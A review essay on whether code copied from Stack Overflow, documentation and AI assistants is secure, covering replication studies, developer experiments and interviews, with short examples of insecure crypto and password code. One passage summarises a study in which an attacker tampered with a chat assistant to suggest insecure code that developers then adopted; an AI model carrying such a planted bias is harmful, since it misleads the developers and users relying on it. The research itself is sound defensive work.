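The function reserves 32 bytes of memory for a name and never releases them. A static analyser can report this as CWE-401, a memory leak. The leak is harmless in a demonstration that greets one person and stops, because the operating system takes the memory back. The same code in a server that runs it for every visitor could let an attacker send requests until the memory runs out.

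An analyser also misses flaws, because it finds only the patterns it has rules for and skips code it cannot parse. Such code is common on forums, where people post fragments. An analyser also cannot determine what a value is for. The C++ code that builds a random string with `rand()` is fine for naming a temporary file but dangerous for creating a password.

Bugiel and Jallow could not repeat the study exactly. Zhang and colleagues had not published their code or named their version of Cppcheck, and the version of Guesslang they had used to filter out other programming languages was no longer available. The repeat left out this filter, relied on Cppcheck to reject anything that wasn't C or C++, and used a newer version of Cppcheck. In an appendix, Bugiel and Jallow give the counts for each combination of tool and data, which makes it possible to separate the causes:

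| Method | 2018 data | 2022 data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, with language filter | 11,748 | | |
| Cppcheck 1.86, no language filter | 16,533 | 20,450 | +23.7% |
| Cppcheck 2.13, no language filter | 24,699 | 30,254 | +22.5% |
| All snippets of five lines or more | 724,784 | 938,643 | +29.5% |

On the same 2018 data, the new method finds 24,699 flawed snippets instead of 11,748, so about 70% of the rise to 30,254 comes from the change in method. With either version of Cppcheck held fixed, the number of flagged snippets grew by less than a quarter, while the total number of snippets grew by 29.5%. Flagged snippets were therefore a slightly smaller share of the total in 2022, which contradicts the paper's statement that the forum now has proportionally more vulnerable snippets. Bugiel and Jallow acknowledge that the older version would have isolated the effect of the forum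 better. They chose the newer one because researchers doing the study later would have used it, which is a fair reason but doesn't help show how the forum changed.

The change of method also undermines the results on edits. In the original study, 1,218 of the 3,645 flawed snippets that people had edited had fewer weaknesses afterwards. The repeat found only 221 such improvements among 5,866. The newer data include the old edits, so activity after 2018 can hardly have erased a thousand improvements. The tools or the counting rules must explain most of the drop, and neither figure reliably measures how often edits help. In both studies, most flawed snippets had never been edited (69% in the original and 81% in the repeat).

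### Python questions and the DICOS detector

Rahman and colleagues searched Python answers for the names of functions that are often used insecurely. Bugiel and Jallow ran Rahman's public code on the 2018 data and got the original numbers, so a change of tool cannot explain why the share of questions with an insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%.

It is still doubtful that people had cleaned up the Python answers. The number of answers in the study rose from 44,966 to 72,202, yet the number of snippets fell from 529,054 to 239,575, and the paper does not explain why. Its percentages imply that the number of questions with an insecure answer fell from about 1,970 to about 590. Over the same period, the number of snippets flagged for code injection, which lets an attacker run their own code in a program, rose from 2,319 to 5,734. The study also covers only questions that Python files on GitHub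 link to, and that selection changes as people add and remove links. In addition, a search for function names cannot distinguish an answer that recommends a risky function from one that warns against it.

The DICOS detector, by Hong and colleagues, looks for insecure posts by comparing the first and latest versions of each post. It checks for changes in functions that matter for security, in words about security in the surrounding text, and in the conditions under which parts of the code run. If it finds at least two of these three kinds of change, it flags the post as insecure. Hong and colleagues checked 1,388 flagged posts and reported that 91% were insecure. Bugiel and Jallow checked 1,788 flagged posts from the 2022 data and confirmed only 194, or 11%.

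They conclude that changes in the forum made the detector worse, but a simpler explanation is that they were running a different detector. The published program had bugs that they had to fix, and some of its methods were incomplete. When they ran it on the original 2020 data, it flagged 26,550 posts, while the original paper reports 12,458. The results also imply that the detector correctly identified roughly 10,000 insecure posts in 2020 but only 3,400 in 2022, even though the newer data include the older posts and their edits. Different people also judged the posts in the two studies. The 11% is therefore poor evidence of a change on Stack Overflow, but it is good evidence that the available version of DICOS should not be used to find insecure code, and that edits which look like security fixes often aren't.

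### Java snippets that stayed insecure

The most convincing of the six repeats found almost no change. Bugiel and Jallow could not rebuild the classifier from the 2017 study of Android apps, so they checked whether later edits had made its published labels wrong. The published list did not say which posts the snippets came from, and they had to search the forum for the code. They traced 2,370 snippets, or 59% of the list, and two researchers read every edit made to them between March 2016 and September 2023.

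Nine snippets had changed label, all from insecure to secure. In one, someone had replaced a short encryption key with a longer one. Of the 687 traced snippets that were insecure in 2016, users had repaired about 1.3% in seven years. The second set of Java snippets, from a later study by the same group, changed even less.

Two readers judged the edits without using a detector, and they agreed almost perfectly. The 1.3% may still be too low, because the 41% of snippets that the researchers failed to trace could include some that users removed because they were dangerous. The method also ignores the 24,767 answers that people had added on related subjects since the first study. Nobody has labelled these answers. Some may contain a safe alternative to an old snippet, and others may repeat its flaw.

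### What comments and edits tell a reader

Users point out security problems far more often than they record a fix. Bugiel and Jallow classified 49 million comments and found about 4 million that concerned security, on 3.1 million posts. Of these posts, 98,139 (about 3%) also had an edit whose note mentioned security. The share of warnings that led to a fix is unknown because the keyword-based classifier can be wrong, some comments may need no fix, and more than two-thirds of all code edits have no note.

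A comment that names a specific flaw is the most useful sign on the page, because the reader can check it against the code. The absence of such a comment is little evidence that the code is safe. The largest group of insecure snippets that Chen and colleagues found had 32 copies of code that accepts any certificate. One of the answers included its own warning, six had a comment about the flaw, and the other 25 had neither, so whether a developer saw a warning depended on which copy came up in the search. An agent has the same problem, and it is worse if the agent's tool removes comments from the page.

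A recent edit is weak evidence that anyone has checked the security of the code. Of the 331 edited posts in the first set of Java snippets, 256 had only cosmetic changes, such as new variable names or formatting. A correction may also appear elsewhere on the page instead of in the insecure answer. Chen and colleagues describe a question about encrypting text in Java whose accepted answer, from 2011, used DES, an insecure cipher. Commenters pointed out the problem, and in 2013 someone posted a secure answer on the same page. A person or an agent that read only the accepted answer would miss the secure answer.

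### Fewer people to correct old answers

New questions on Stack Overflow have almost stopped since these studies. December 2025 had 78% fewer than a year earlier (Techzine, *Stack Overflow in freefall*). AI tools are only part of the explanation, because the decline began around 2014 (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Stack overflow is almost dead*).

Common questions disappeared first. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes an analysis of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, posts on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. Common questions are the most likely to lead a developer back to an old, popular answer, and they give experts a reason to post a newer one. A developer who gets the code from an AI tool instead doesn't visit the page, so they don't leave a comment there.

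Old answers will probably receive fewer corrections as a result, but no study has measured this yet. Bugiel and Jallow's comment and edit data end in June 2022, before ChatGPT, when the share of comments about security was still rising. If the first warning about a flaw takes almost four years, the average in Jallow and colleagues' GitHub study, then warnings about code posted in 2022 would come in 2026, when few people may be left to write them. However, the number of new questions only shows how many people are asking, and those who read and edit old posts may not have left as quickly.

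## Experiments with developers who look up code

An experiment can provide the comparison group that searches of published software lack. Researchers give every developer the same task, decide which source each may use, and compare the code. If they assign the sources at random, the groups should be about equally skilled, so a large difference in the code probably comes from the source.

### Android developers limited to one source

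Acar, Backes and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *You Get Where You're Looking for* (2016) and again in a magazine article (2017). They first surveyed 295 Android developers. Most of those who had looked up certificates or encryption said they had approached it much like any other programming problem. Developers usually started with search engines and Stack Overflow.

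The researchers recruited 54 people in and around Washington, DC, and in two German university towns. All had taken an Android course or had at least a year's experience, and all had passed a short test. Most (89%) were students, and eight worked as Android programmers. The researchers assigned them in rotation to four groups. One group could use only Stack Overflow, one only the official Android documentation, and one only two books. The last group could use any website as well as the books. Rotation works much like random assignment if nobody arranges the order in which people arrive.

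Everyone worked on the same location-tracking app and had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks. The researchers had checked that every source contained a secure solution to each task. They did not instruct participants to write secure code.

| Task | A secure solution | An insecure solution |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to an encrypted connection although the certificate names a different server | Accept only this certificate, or insist on a correct one | Accept any certificate |
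| Let the developer's other apps use a service in this app | Admit only apps with the same developer's signature | Open the service to every app |
| Store the user's name and password | Use storage that only this app can read | Use storage that other apps can read |
| Make a button call customer support | Open the phone's dialler | Place the call directly |

In the last task the two solutions differ by one word:

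```java
startActivity(new Intent(Intent.ACTION_DIAL, Uri.parse("tel:5550100")));
startActivity(new Intent(Intent.ACTION_CALL, Uri.parse("tel:5550100")));
```

The first line opens the dialler with the number filled in, and the user presses the call button. The second line places the call directly, so the app needs a permission that the first line doesn't require. Requesting an unnecessary permission is a much milder fault than accepting any certificate, but the researchers counted both as insecure.

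Two reviewers checked whether each solution worked and then judged the security of those that did:

| Source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 | 73% |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 | 86% |

The Stack Overflow group solved 67% of its tasks and the book group 66%, but the group with the official documentation solved only 40%. The Stack Overflow and official documentation groups differed significantly in both how often their code worked (p = 0.015) and how secure it was (p = 0.005). The book group's working code was also significantly more secure than the Stack Overflow group's. The difference between the free-choice and Stack Overflow groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

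### Code that works and code that is safe

Acar and colleagues conclude that Stack Overflow helps developers write working code but makes it less secure. In their experiment, the Stack Overflow and documentation groups were about the same size, and each produced 18 secure working solutions. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 insecure ones, compared with 3 in the documentation group. So the documentation group produced less insecure code mostly because it finished fewer tasks.

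The percentages in the table's last column are also hard to compare, because they leave out everyone who failed. If the documentation group finished mainly the easier tasks, or if only its best programmers finished anything, its 86% would be high for that reason alone. The secure-and-correct rate avoids this problem by counting every task. That rate is about a third for Stack Overflow, official documentation and free choice, and nearly half for books. With only 13 or 14 people in each group, the higher rate for books could easily be due to chance.

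The result partly shows what developers do when they find no snippet. Many had no working code after half an hour. At work they would have had to keep trying, and the experiment cannot show whether they would then have found the proper solution or an insecure shortcut.

The researchers watched participants work and asked them to think aloud, which helps to explain the trade-off. People with the documentation or books could often describe the secure solution correctly but couldn't turn it into code. One knew that the apps' signatures had to match but not how to code this. Stack Overflow users had code they could paste, sometimes without understanding it. Some recognised the danger and pasted it anyway, including one who said, "but for a real app, you should not do this!"

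The forum pages that participants opened did little to protect them from insecure code. Of the 41 relevant pages they visited, 20 had ready-to-use code. Ten of those 20 had only insecure code, and only three of those ten discussed the risk.

Participants who were free to choose their sources opened more pages of official documentation than of Stack Overflow, but their results more closely resembled those of the Stack Overflow group. The researchers noticed that these participants read the documentation first and often pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow when time was running out. If this is typical, better documentation will help only if developers can get working code from it as quickly as from the forum.

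In 79% of the tasks, participants never mentioned security while thinking aloud, and only four of the 54 people typed "secure" or "security" into a search. In the encrypted-connection task, 20 people mentioned security, but nine of them later gave up because the task seemed too difficult or too slow.

The 14 current or recent professional programmers completed more tasks than the other participants (2.8 on average, compared with 2.1), but almost the same share of their working code was secure (69%, compared with 66%). Only three of them were in the Stack Overflow group, so the experiment shows little about how professionals treat forum code.

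### Cryptographic libraries and their examples

The same team then kept the task constant and varied the library, the ready-made code a program uses for a job such as encryption. For *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues invited Python developers from GitHub, and 256 completed the study. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five libraries and one of two sets of tasks, which used either a single shared key or a pair of public and private keys. This time they made the need for security plain by asking participants to imagine writing software for people who collect sensitive evidence in dangerous places and whose devices might fall into the wrong hands.

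Two of the libraries, PyCrypto and M2Crypto, leave choices such as the cipher to the developer. The other three, Keyczar, PyNaCl and cryptography.io, aim to be easier to use safely and make many of those choices themselves. These two lines both encrypt a text:

```python
ciphertext = AES.new(key).encrypt(padded_text)
ciphertext = Fernet(key).encrypt(text)
```

The first line uses PyCrypto and doesn't specify a mode, so the library defaults to the weak ECB mode. The second uses cryptography.io, whose Fernet function selects a safe cipher and mode automatically. Both lines work in an ordinary test.

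Compared with PyCrypto, the odds that a working solution was secure (the chance that it was secure divided by the chance that it was not) were about 11 times as high with PyNaCl, 19 times with cryptography.io and 25 times with Keyczar. M2Crypto was not clearly better than PyCrypto. The advantage of cryptography.io nearly vanished in the tasks with a pair of keys, where developers mostly had to use a lower layer of the library and make the security choices themselves. This contrast within one library is good evidence that safe defaults help developers write secure code.

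Keyczar shows a similar trade-off. Participants disliked its documentation and produced only 23 working solutions with it, but 18 of those were secure. A developer at work who could not get Keyczar to run might well switch to PyCrypto.

Part of Keyczar's lead may also come from who stayed in the study. Of the 1,571 people who agreed to take part, most left early, and more left when the library was difficult. About 30% of those assigned PyCrypto and the shared-key tasks finished with usable answers, compared with only 10% of those assigned Keyczar and the key-pair tasks. Those who persisted with a difficult library may have been better programmers, and random assignment at the start cannot correct for that.

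Acar and colleagues conclude that good documentation and easy examples can make up for a complicated library when the aim is working code, but not secure code. Their results on pasted code fit this pattern. Solutions in which the developer had pasted code had about three times the odds of working, but pasting did not improve the statistical model of security enough for the researchers to include it. Participants chose whether to paste, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

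Security depended on which example people found. PyCrypto and M2Crypto both let developers choose the cipher. The first Google results for PyCrypto encryption used the insecure cipher DES, and those for M2Crypto used AES. Eleven people using PyCrypto chose DES, and nine of them named blog or Stack Overflow posts that contained insecure snippets. Nobody using M2Crypto chose a weak cipher. The researchers did not plan this comparison and the groups were small, but it comes close to an experiment on the effect of the examples.

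Official examples were not always safe. PyCrypto's documentation showed encryption in ECB mode, which is weak, and 23 of the PyCrypto solutions to the encryption task used a weak mode. Developers can also make a safe example insecure when they adapt it. The documentation of cryptography.io showed how to turn a password into a key with a random salt, an extra value that makes equal passwords produce different keys. It did not explain why the salt should be random, and ten people used a fixed one.

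Developers often failed to notice such mistakes. In 78 of 396 cases (20%), participants wrote insecure code but told the researchers it was secure.

### Password storage with and without a request for security

A website should never store its users' passwords as plain text, because anyone who steals the database could then read them. It should store a salted hash, a fingerprint from which it is hard to recover the password. In the Java framework Spring, the difference can be as small as this:

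```java
user.setPassword(password);
user.setPassword(new BCryptPasswordEncoder().encode(password));
```

*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2017) studied 20 computer science students who had to write the registration code for a social network. Users can register and log in whether or not this code stores passwords securely, provided that the login code matches it. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) added 22 students, dropped two of the first 20 and analysed all 40 together, so it does not independently confirm the first paper.

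The students came from the University of Bonn, received 100 euros and had up to eight hours. The researchers told half of them to store the passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about how easy certain programming tools are to use. Half of each group worked with Spring, which has functions for hashing passwords, and half with JavaServer Faces, which leaves hashing to the programmer. The researchers assigned students at random while balancing the groups for skill.

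| | Asked for security | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 20 |
| Tried to protect the passwords | 14 | 2 |
| Submitted code that protected them | 12 | 0 |

The standard was lenient, since any use of a hash function counted as protection, but no student met it unless the researchers had asked for security. The request multiplied the odds of trying to provide security by about 19. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 220, but chance alone is a very unlikely explanation for the effect. Among the students asked for security, 7 of the 10 who used Spring succeeded, compared with 5 of the 10 who didn't. The framework may have mattered too, but these numbers are too small to tell.

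Six students did not try, even though the researchers had asked them to. They said technical problems had stopped them, and three never got registration to work. Like the participants in the Android experiment, they wanted working code first.

Of the 20 students who were not asked to store passwords securely, eight did not know that passwords need hashing and salting. Three said that making the program work was more important to them, and two said that security was not part of the task. Some might have taken more care with a real product, but people also overestimate how careful they would be. Of the 14 students who were asked for secure storage and believed they had achieved it, nine said they would have stored the passwords securely without being asked. Only two of the 20 who were not asked tried to do so.

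The result of 0 out of 20 does not give a rate for developers in general. Naiakshina and colleagues cite an experiment in which 307 GitHub users completed a short password-storage function. Like the students, these users were not asked for security, but only 17% stored the passwords as plain text. They had more experience, and their task drew attention to the password, whereas the students had to build a whole registration system. Asking for security does not guarantee it from professionals either. In another experiment the researchers cite, eight freelancers knew that the law required their website to be secure, and two still stored passwords as plain text.

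### Whether copied code was more secure

All 12 students who protected the passwords had copied code for doing so from the web, and none of the 23 who had not copied such code protected them. Naiakshina and colleagues call this a strong positive effect of copying and contrast it with the earlier findings about Stack Overflow.

Some students who were not counted as copying had also pasted code, but it was code for storing user data in general, which they adapted for passwords. The comparison was therefore between students who looked for a way to protect passwords and students who didn't. Of the 17 who copied password code, 14 had received the request for security, so the request probably led students to search, and the search led them to safe code. Still, none of these students wrote secure password storage without an example.

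The security of the developers' programs depended on the pages they used. Nine of the 12 scored 6 out of 7 on the researchers' scale, using pages where every example was good. The other three used weaker or older pages. One copied a setting of 1,000 rounds of hashing from a 2013 tutorial, although the recommended number had since risen to 10,000. Another copied code built on the weak hash function SHA-1. The third combined code from four pages and left out the salt, because the example required one but did not show how to make it.

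Two students copied code from web pages whose examples stored passwords as plain text. The student who had been told to store passwords securely used the code to get registration working, then added a proper hash function. The other, who had not been told this, left the code as it was.

These results are compatible with the Android experiment. Students who search for how to hash passwords are looking for security, and the pages they find tend to show a secure method, but developers who search for a certificate error want to get rid of the error, and they can do that with an empty TrustManager, which accepts any certificate.

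### Warnings and safer snippets on the forum

If developers choose from the examples in front of them, changing what they see may help. Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography*, built a modified version of the forum that used a neural network to classify encryption snippets as secure or insecure. The site then displayed warnings and directed readers to safer snippets for the same purpose. In a test, developers who used the modified site wrote working code that was often more secure.

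With a safer snippet on the same page, developers don't have to choose between code that works now and code that is safe. An ordinary warning in a comment identifies the bad code but leaves their problem unsolved. However, the safer snippet helps only developers who visit the modified site.

### Search results with secure examples first

Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021), in *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, put the remedy in the search engine, so that developers don't need to notice it. They first asked 192 developers to search for help with encryption tasks in Java. From these searches, they estimated that Google's top three results included an insecure Stack Overflow page about 23% of the time and a secure one about 9% of the time. Those three results received 79% of the clicks.

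The researchers then built a version of Google Search that moved pages with secure code up and pages with insecure code down. It put complete examples at the top because a developer who finds a harmless but incomplete snippet, such as one that encrypts text without showing how to make the key, has to search again. The new ranking cut the estimated chance of an insecure page in the top three results to almost zero.

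To see whether this changed the code, they randomly assigned 218 GitHub users to the new order (118 people) or Google's own (100 people). Each had three short tasks: setting up a cipher, making a key and making the random starting value that some modes of encryption need. The researchers did not mention security. Of the clicks on pages that the researchers had labelled, 84% went to insecure ones with Google's order, compared with about a third with the new order.

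The effect on the code was much smaller:

| Searches per task | Secure solutions out of 3, Google's order | Secure solutions out of 3, new order |
|---|---|---|
| Median or fewer | about 1.6 | about 1.6 |
| More than the median | about 1.6 | about 1.9 |

There was no clear difference between the groups as a whole. In one of the published models, the new order raised the odds of a secure solution by about 9%, but the margin of error runs from a 24% decrease to a 55% increase. The odds of working code were about 38% lower with the new order. The researchers attribute this to more people in that group making little effort to search.

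Their claim that re-ranking improves security therefore depends on people who searched a lot. In the group with the new order, the odds of a secure solution rose by about 13% with each additional search per task, a statistically significant increase. This may be because a better search engine helps only those who use it, but participants decided for themselves how often to search, and those who searched more may have been more careful. The published model also lists no separate effect of searching for the group with Google's order, so the test may show only that security rose with searching in one group, not that it rose faster than in the other.

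The experiment shows that the order of results strongly influences which pages developers open. It offers at most suggestive evidence that the order also affects their code. Participants could also open an ordinary search page or reuse their own old code, which would have weakened any real effect.

### Which causal claims survive

These experiments are all several years old. The Android experiment predates Google's configuration file for trusting a company's own certificate authority. The library experiment used Python 2.7, which is no longer supported, and the people who were led to DES by Google were using the search results of that time. Many developers would now ask an AI assistant the same questions. The exact percentages are therefore out of date, and claims about causes are still useful only if they don't depend on a particular page or library.

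The best-supported claim is that asking people to write secure code changes what they write. The researchers assigned the request at random, and the effect was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, even with a sample of 40. All the participants were students at one university, so the size of the effect among professionals is unknown.

Safe defaults in a library also make code more secure. The differences were large, appeared among experienced developers, and shrank when developers had to make the choices themselves. The high dropout rate makes the exact odds unreliable, but it is very unlikely to explain the contrast between the two layers of cryptography.io.

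In the Android experiment, developers working under time pressure finished more code with access to Stack Overflow than with the official documentation, and much of the additional code was insecure. There is no evidence that access to the forum reduced the number of secure solutions, so the experiment supports a narrower claim than critics of Stack Overflow often make. With more than half an hour for each task, the documentation group might have finished more tasks, and the Stack Overflow group might have replaced some of its snippets.

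None of these experiments randomly assigned some developers to copy code and others to write it themselves, so the effect of copying itself on security remains untested. In the library and password studies, the flaws in people's programs often matched the flaws in the examples they had used.

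## Why developers trust examples and AI suggestions

Experiments show that developers often use insecure examples, but they don't always show why developers trust them. *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums* (Bai, Akgul and Mazurek, 2019) asked developers whose published code seemed to contain such an example. The researchers picked Stack Overflow snippets with well-known encryption flaws, such as fixed keys, and searched GitHub for close matches. They then e-mailed about 2,250 developers who had edited the matching files, without mentioning security. Of these, 133 completed a survey and 15 gave interviews, in which the researchers explained the flaw and asked how it had come about.

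More than half of the survey respondents (73) had the same flaw in their projects. It concerns code that turns a password into an encryption key by repeating a calculation many times, which slows down an attacker who tries one password after another. This Java expression, from one of the snippets, sets the number of repetitions to 20:

```java
new PBEParameterSpec(salt, 20)
```

The researchers counted anything below 1,000 repetitions as insecure. With 20, an attacker can try passwords 50 times as fast as with 1,000, but the program encrypts and decrypts just as well.

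Developers in the study by Bai and colleagues, and in similar studies, gave four main reasons for trusting an example: the code runs, other people have approved it, the source seems authoritative, or security is someone else's job. Bai and colleagues had no comparison group of developers who used forum code safely, so they could not tell which reasons lead to insecure code.

### The code runs

In the survey, 104 people explained how they judge code from forums. Twenty said they ran it and kept it if it did what they wanted. As one put it, "I try them out, if they work, I use them."

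Another 54 described more careful checks, such as reading the logic, looking for good coding style or writing tests. Seventeen said they rarely or never used forum code directly, although the researchers had found all of them through a match with a forum snippet. Some matches may have been wrong, or a collaborator may have added the code, but some people were probably embarrassed to admit copying. The researchers checked the matches of all 15 interviewees by hand and found every one correct.

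Of 43 open-source contributors in the survey who had consulted security code on Stack Overflow, 36 described a way of checking it. The most common, which 19 mentioned, was to try to understand how the code works. This helps only if the developer knows what to look for. A developer can follow every step of the password code above without knowing that 20 repetitions are too few.

The interview results were less reassuring. Twelve interviewees had used forums while working on the flawed project, and only four of them said they had considered security when they did. One said he had needed encryption quickly, "not how it works". The survey covered general habits, while the interviews covered one project in which the researchers had just pointed out a flaw, so interviewees had less room to describe what they thought they ought to do.

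### Other people have approved it

Only 16 of the 104 respondents mentioned feedback from other users, such as votes, comments or the writer's reputation. Far more people agree that feedback matters when asked about it directly. In a survey of 89 Stack Overflow users by Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Oliveto (2018), *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code*, more than 80% agreed that votes and accepted answers helped them separate good code from bad. This trust is misplaced for security, since Chen and colleagues found that neither scores nor acceptance distinguished secure answers from insecure ones.

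Votes and comments can warn readers only if people who have problems report them. In the same survey, 57 of 87 people had run into a problem with a snippet they reused, and 36 of the 57 had never reported one. Among those who had, ten had written a comment and eight had voted the answer down.

Even if developers reported problems diligently, their reports would reveal few security flaws. The problems people described were mostly code that solved a slightly different problem (40 people), outdated code (39) and code that did not solve the stated problem (28). A developer notices these when the program fails, but a program with a fixed encryption key still runs. The researchers recruited mainly through Facebook and a Thai technology site, so the exact percentages may not hold for other developers.

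Some developers want more than votes. Lopez, Thun and colleagues (2019), in *Taking the Middle Path*, drew on their earlier studies of engineers in offices and of security discussions on Stack Overflow. The engineers found votes useful for picking out promising answers, but they often needed to talk through a security problem with someone to solve it. They also said they could rarely paste code without adapting it. A knowledgeable person can point out things a vote total can't show, for example that an answer is safe only for test data.

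### The source seems authoritative

Developers may also trust code because its writer is an expert or because it comes from a respected project. Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues (2018), in *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow*, asked 201 users with high reputations whether they kept their answers current. For 131 of them, someone had pointed out outdated code in at least one answer. More than half of these 131 said they frequently fixed such code, while 26 said they rarely or never did. Most experts therefore seem willing to maintain their answers, but they depend on readers to report problems, and most readers in the other survey had not done so.

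Experts who answer questions also do not always post their best work. One wrote that answers are usually workarounds, adding that "even MY best answer on SO is a workaround".

Code from a respected project can become outdated in the same way. The researchers compared Java snippets in accepted answers with 111 open-source projects and found strong evidence that people had copied 153 snippets from a project to the forum. The projects had since changed the code in 100 of these, and ten of the old versions had bugs. One answer from 2009 contained a function for displaying file sizes from Hadoop, a widely used system for processing large amounts of data. Hadoop's developers rewrote the function in 2013 because it could go wrong when several parts of a program used it at once. The forum still showed the old version in October 2017, so someone who trusted it because of Hadoop's reputation would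 have received code that Hadoop itself no longer used.

Developers seldom treat their choice of source as a security decision. In *Schrödinger's Security*, Van der Linden, Anthonysamy and colleagues (2020) gave 44 app developers six short tasks and asked them to explain each choice. In one task, the developers imagined setting up a secure connection with an encryption library they found confusing, and ranked five places to look for help. A ranking counted as secure if it put the official documentation in the top two places and Stack Overflow in the bottom two. About ten people (23%) ranked them this way, but only one person gave security as a reason. In another task, where the developers chose which of three faults in a piece of code to fix, 19 people (43%) gave a security reason.

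The rule for deciding which rankings count as secure is debatable. It rests partly on the Android experiment by Acar and colleagues, and it counts a ranking as insecure if it puts the documentation first and Stack Overflow third. The reasons people gave for their rankings are better evidence because they don't depend on that rule. Some people ranked the sources by convenience, and one explained his order as "Least to most effort".

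A second survey by the same team, of 274 Android developers, had similar results. About nine in ten agreed that the code they write affects their app's security, but fewer than half agreed that the places they go to for help affect it. A developer with this view may check a snippet's code carefully without asking who wrote it, when, or why.

### Security is someone else's job

Of the 15 people Bai and colleagues interviewed, five said they would need someone to review their code for security to avoid similar flaws. Two wanted to leave security to an outside service, and two wished for a tool to highlight risky lines. Relying on others can be reasonable in a company with a security team. Lopez and colleagues found that engineers often understood common vulnerabilities and the need to protect data, but relied on safeguards that others in the company had put in place. The researchers suggest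 that such engineers may lack the authority, rather than the knowledge, to make security decisions.

That explanation fits few of the GitHub projects. Nine of the 15 interviewees had written their projects alone, so there was usually no colleague to catch the flaw.

Seven interviewees said the flaw did not matter in their project. Some pointed out that few people used the program or that it was used only for internal, offline tasks. One sold a program for cheating in a game and had used encryption only to give each subscriber an identifier. He may well have been right that an attacker would gain little by breaking it. Others may have been defensive because the researchers had just told them about a mistake.

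Most of the 15 developers interviewed did not fix the flaw in their code, even though they knew about it. Eleven said they knew how to fix it. After the interviews, two fixed it, one deleted the project, another closed his GitHub account, and the other 11 changed nothing. Lack of knowledge therefore can't explain why most of the flaws stayed in the code, though it probably helps explain how they got there.

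### What professionals said about early AI assistants

A suggestion from an AI assistant has no votes or named author, which are two of the usual reasons developers trust a forum answer. For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024. Most used ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, and about half said these tools had replaced search engines and forums for them.

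Most participants said they didn't trust the security of the suggestions. Their distrust came mainly from general experience with poor code, such as suggestions that didn't run or used outdated functions. Few had come across a security flaw. One of those few said that ChatGPT's code didn't hash passwords unless he specifically asked for it.

Participants commonly described three steps for checking suggestions:

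1. Almost all said they read the code first. Some looked for security problems, but most were more concerned with whether it would work, and one said he did not check security at all.
2. Many then ran the code and fixed whatever failed, sometimes with the assistant's help.
3. About half said that colleagues reviewed the code before it joined the project, usually in the same way as code written by people.

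The first two steps closely resemble what Bai's respondents said about forum code. These steps will reveal a missing function but probably not a missing security check. Some participants also thought the short pieces of code they requested were too small to be dangerous. But the empty TrustManager is only eight lines long, and a single value is enough to make the password code above insecure.

Almost all participants said that the person who uses an assistant is responsible for any flaw in its code, and one compared this to pasting code from Stack Overflow. But some complained that assistants leave out security measures unless the user asks for them, so users who accept responsibility still need to know what to ask for.

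The participants were probably more careful than most developers. The researchers recruited people who dealt with security at least sometimes, and eight were security specialists. The group averaged 55 points on a standard questionnaire about their own security skills, compared with 24 for freelance developers in an earlier study.

The team also read 68 Reddit posts and 122 comments about programming with AI to see what people say when no researcher asks about security. Two of the posts and none of the comments were specifically about security. Twenty-four comments warned that AI code is often poor and that people should not rely on it.

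### Experiments with earlier assistants

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested whether an assistant changes the code people write. They randomly gave some participants an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. After exclusions, 33 people had the assistant and 14 did not. Most were students, and 15% were professionals. Everyone could use the web, so the experiment compared web search plus an assistant with web search alone.

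The researchers analysed five tasks, including encrypting a text, opening files only from a permitted folder and adding a student's name to a database. They told participants that the tasks were related to security. In four of the five, the group with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for programming experience and earlier exposure to security. People with the assistant were also more likely to believe that their code was secure.

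The second result matters because people who think their code is secure have little reason to check it again. The Python library experiment by Acar and colleagues shows that such overconfidence predates AI.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter too. Those who gave it detailed instructions or specified the functions it should use got more secure code. When people fed its earlier output back as a new request, it sometimes repeated or magnified a flaw. Participants chose their own way of working, so the more successful ones may have been better programmers.

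*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) tested how developers respond when an attacker has tampered with a model to make it suggest insecure code. Professional developers who used a tampered chat assistant put insecure code into their programs more often than those who used a tampered autocomplete tool or no tool. The experiment shows that professionals accept insecure suggestions, but it did not measure how often an ordinary assistant makes them.

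These results come from tools that developers have since replaced, and other studies from the period found smaller effects. Klemmer and colleagues cite an experiment with C code in which people with an assistant made about 10% more security errors than people without one. Perry and colleagues had mixed results on their C task. Klemmer and colleagues also cite a 2023 repeat of a well-known test of Copilot, in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from about 37% to 27%. That test involved no users, so it doesn't show whether people had become better at rejecting the insecure ones.

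In a later experiment, Serafini and colleagues altered ChatGPT's answers to include insecure code, such as password storage with the outdated hash function MD5. Developers often trusted these answers and did not check them properly. Fewer used the insecure code when the researchers added security prompts and guidelines, which agrees with the finding that students stored passwords more securely when asked to.

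### Engineers observed with a coding agent

People may not check code as carefully as they say in interviews, so Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) combined interviews with observation in *From Preventive to Reactive*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 15 professional engineers with one to five years of experience. Each engineer first answered questions about security and AI tools, and 14 then worked with Gemini CLI, a coding agent, while a researcher watched. The agent ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that is now several generations old.

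The engineers could choose to add a feature to a web application, set up a new project or repair a function that mixed up files when several users uploaded them at once. The instructions included no security requirements, but each task involved a security risk.

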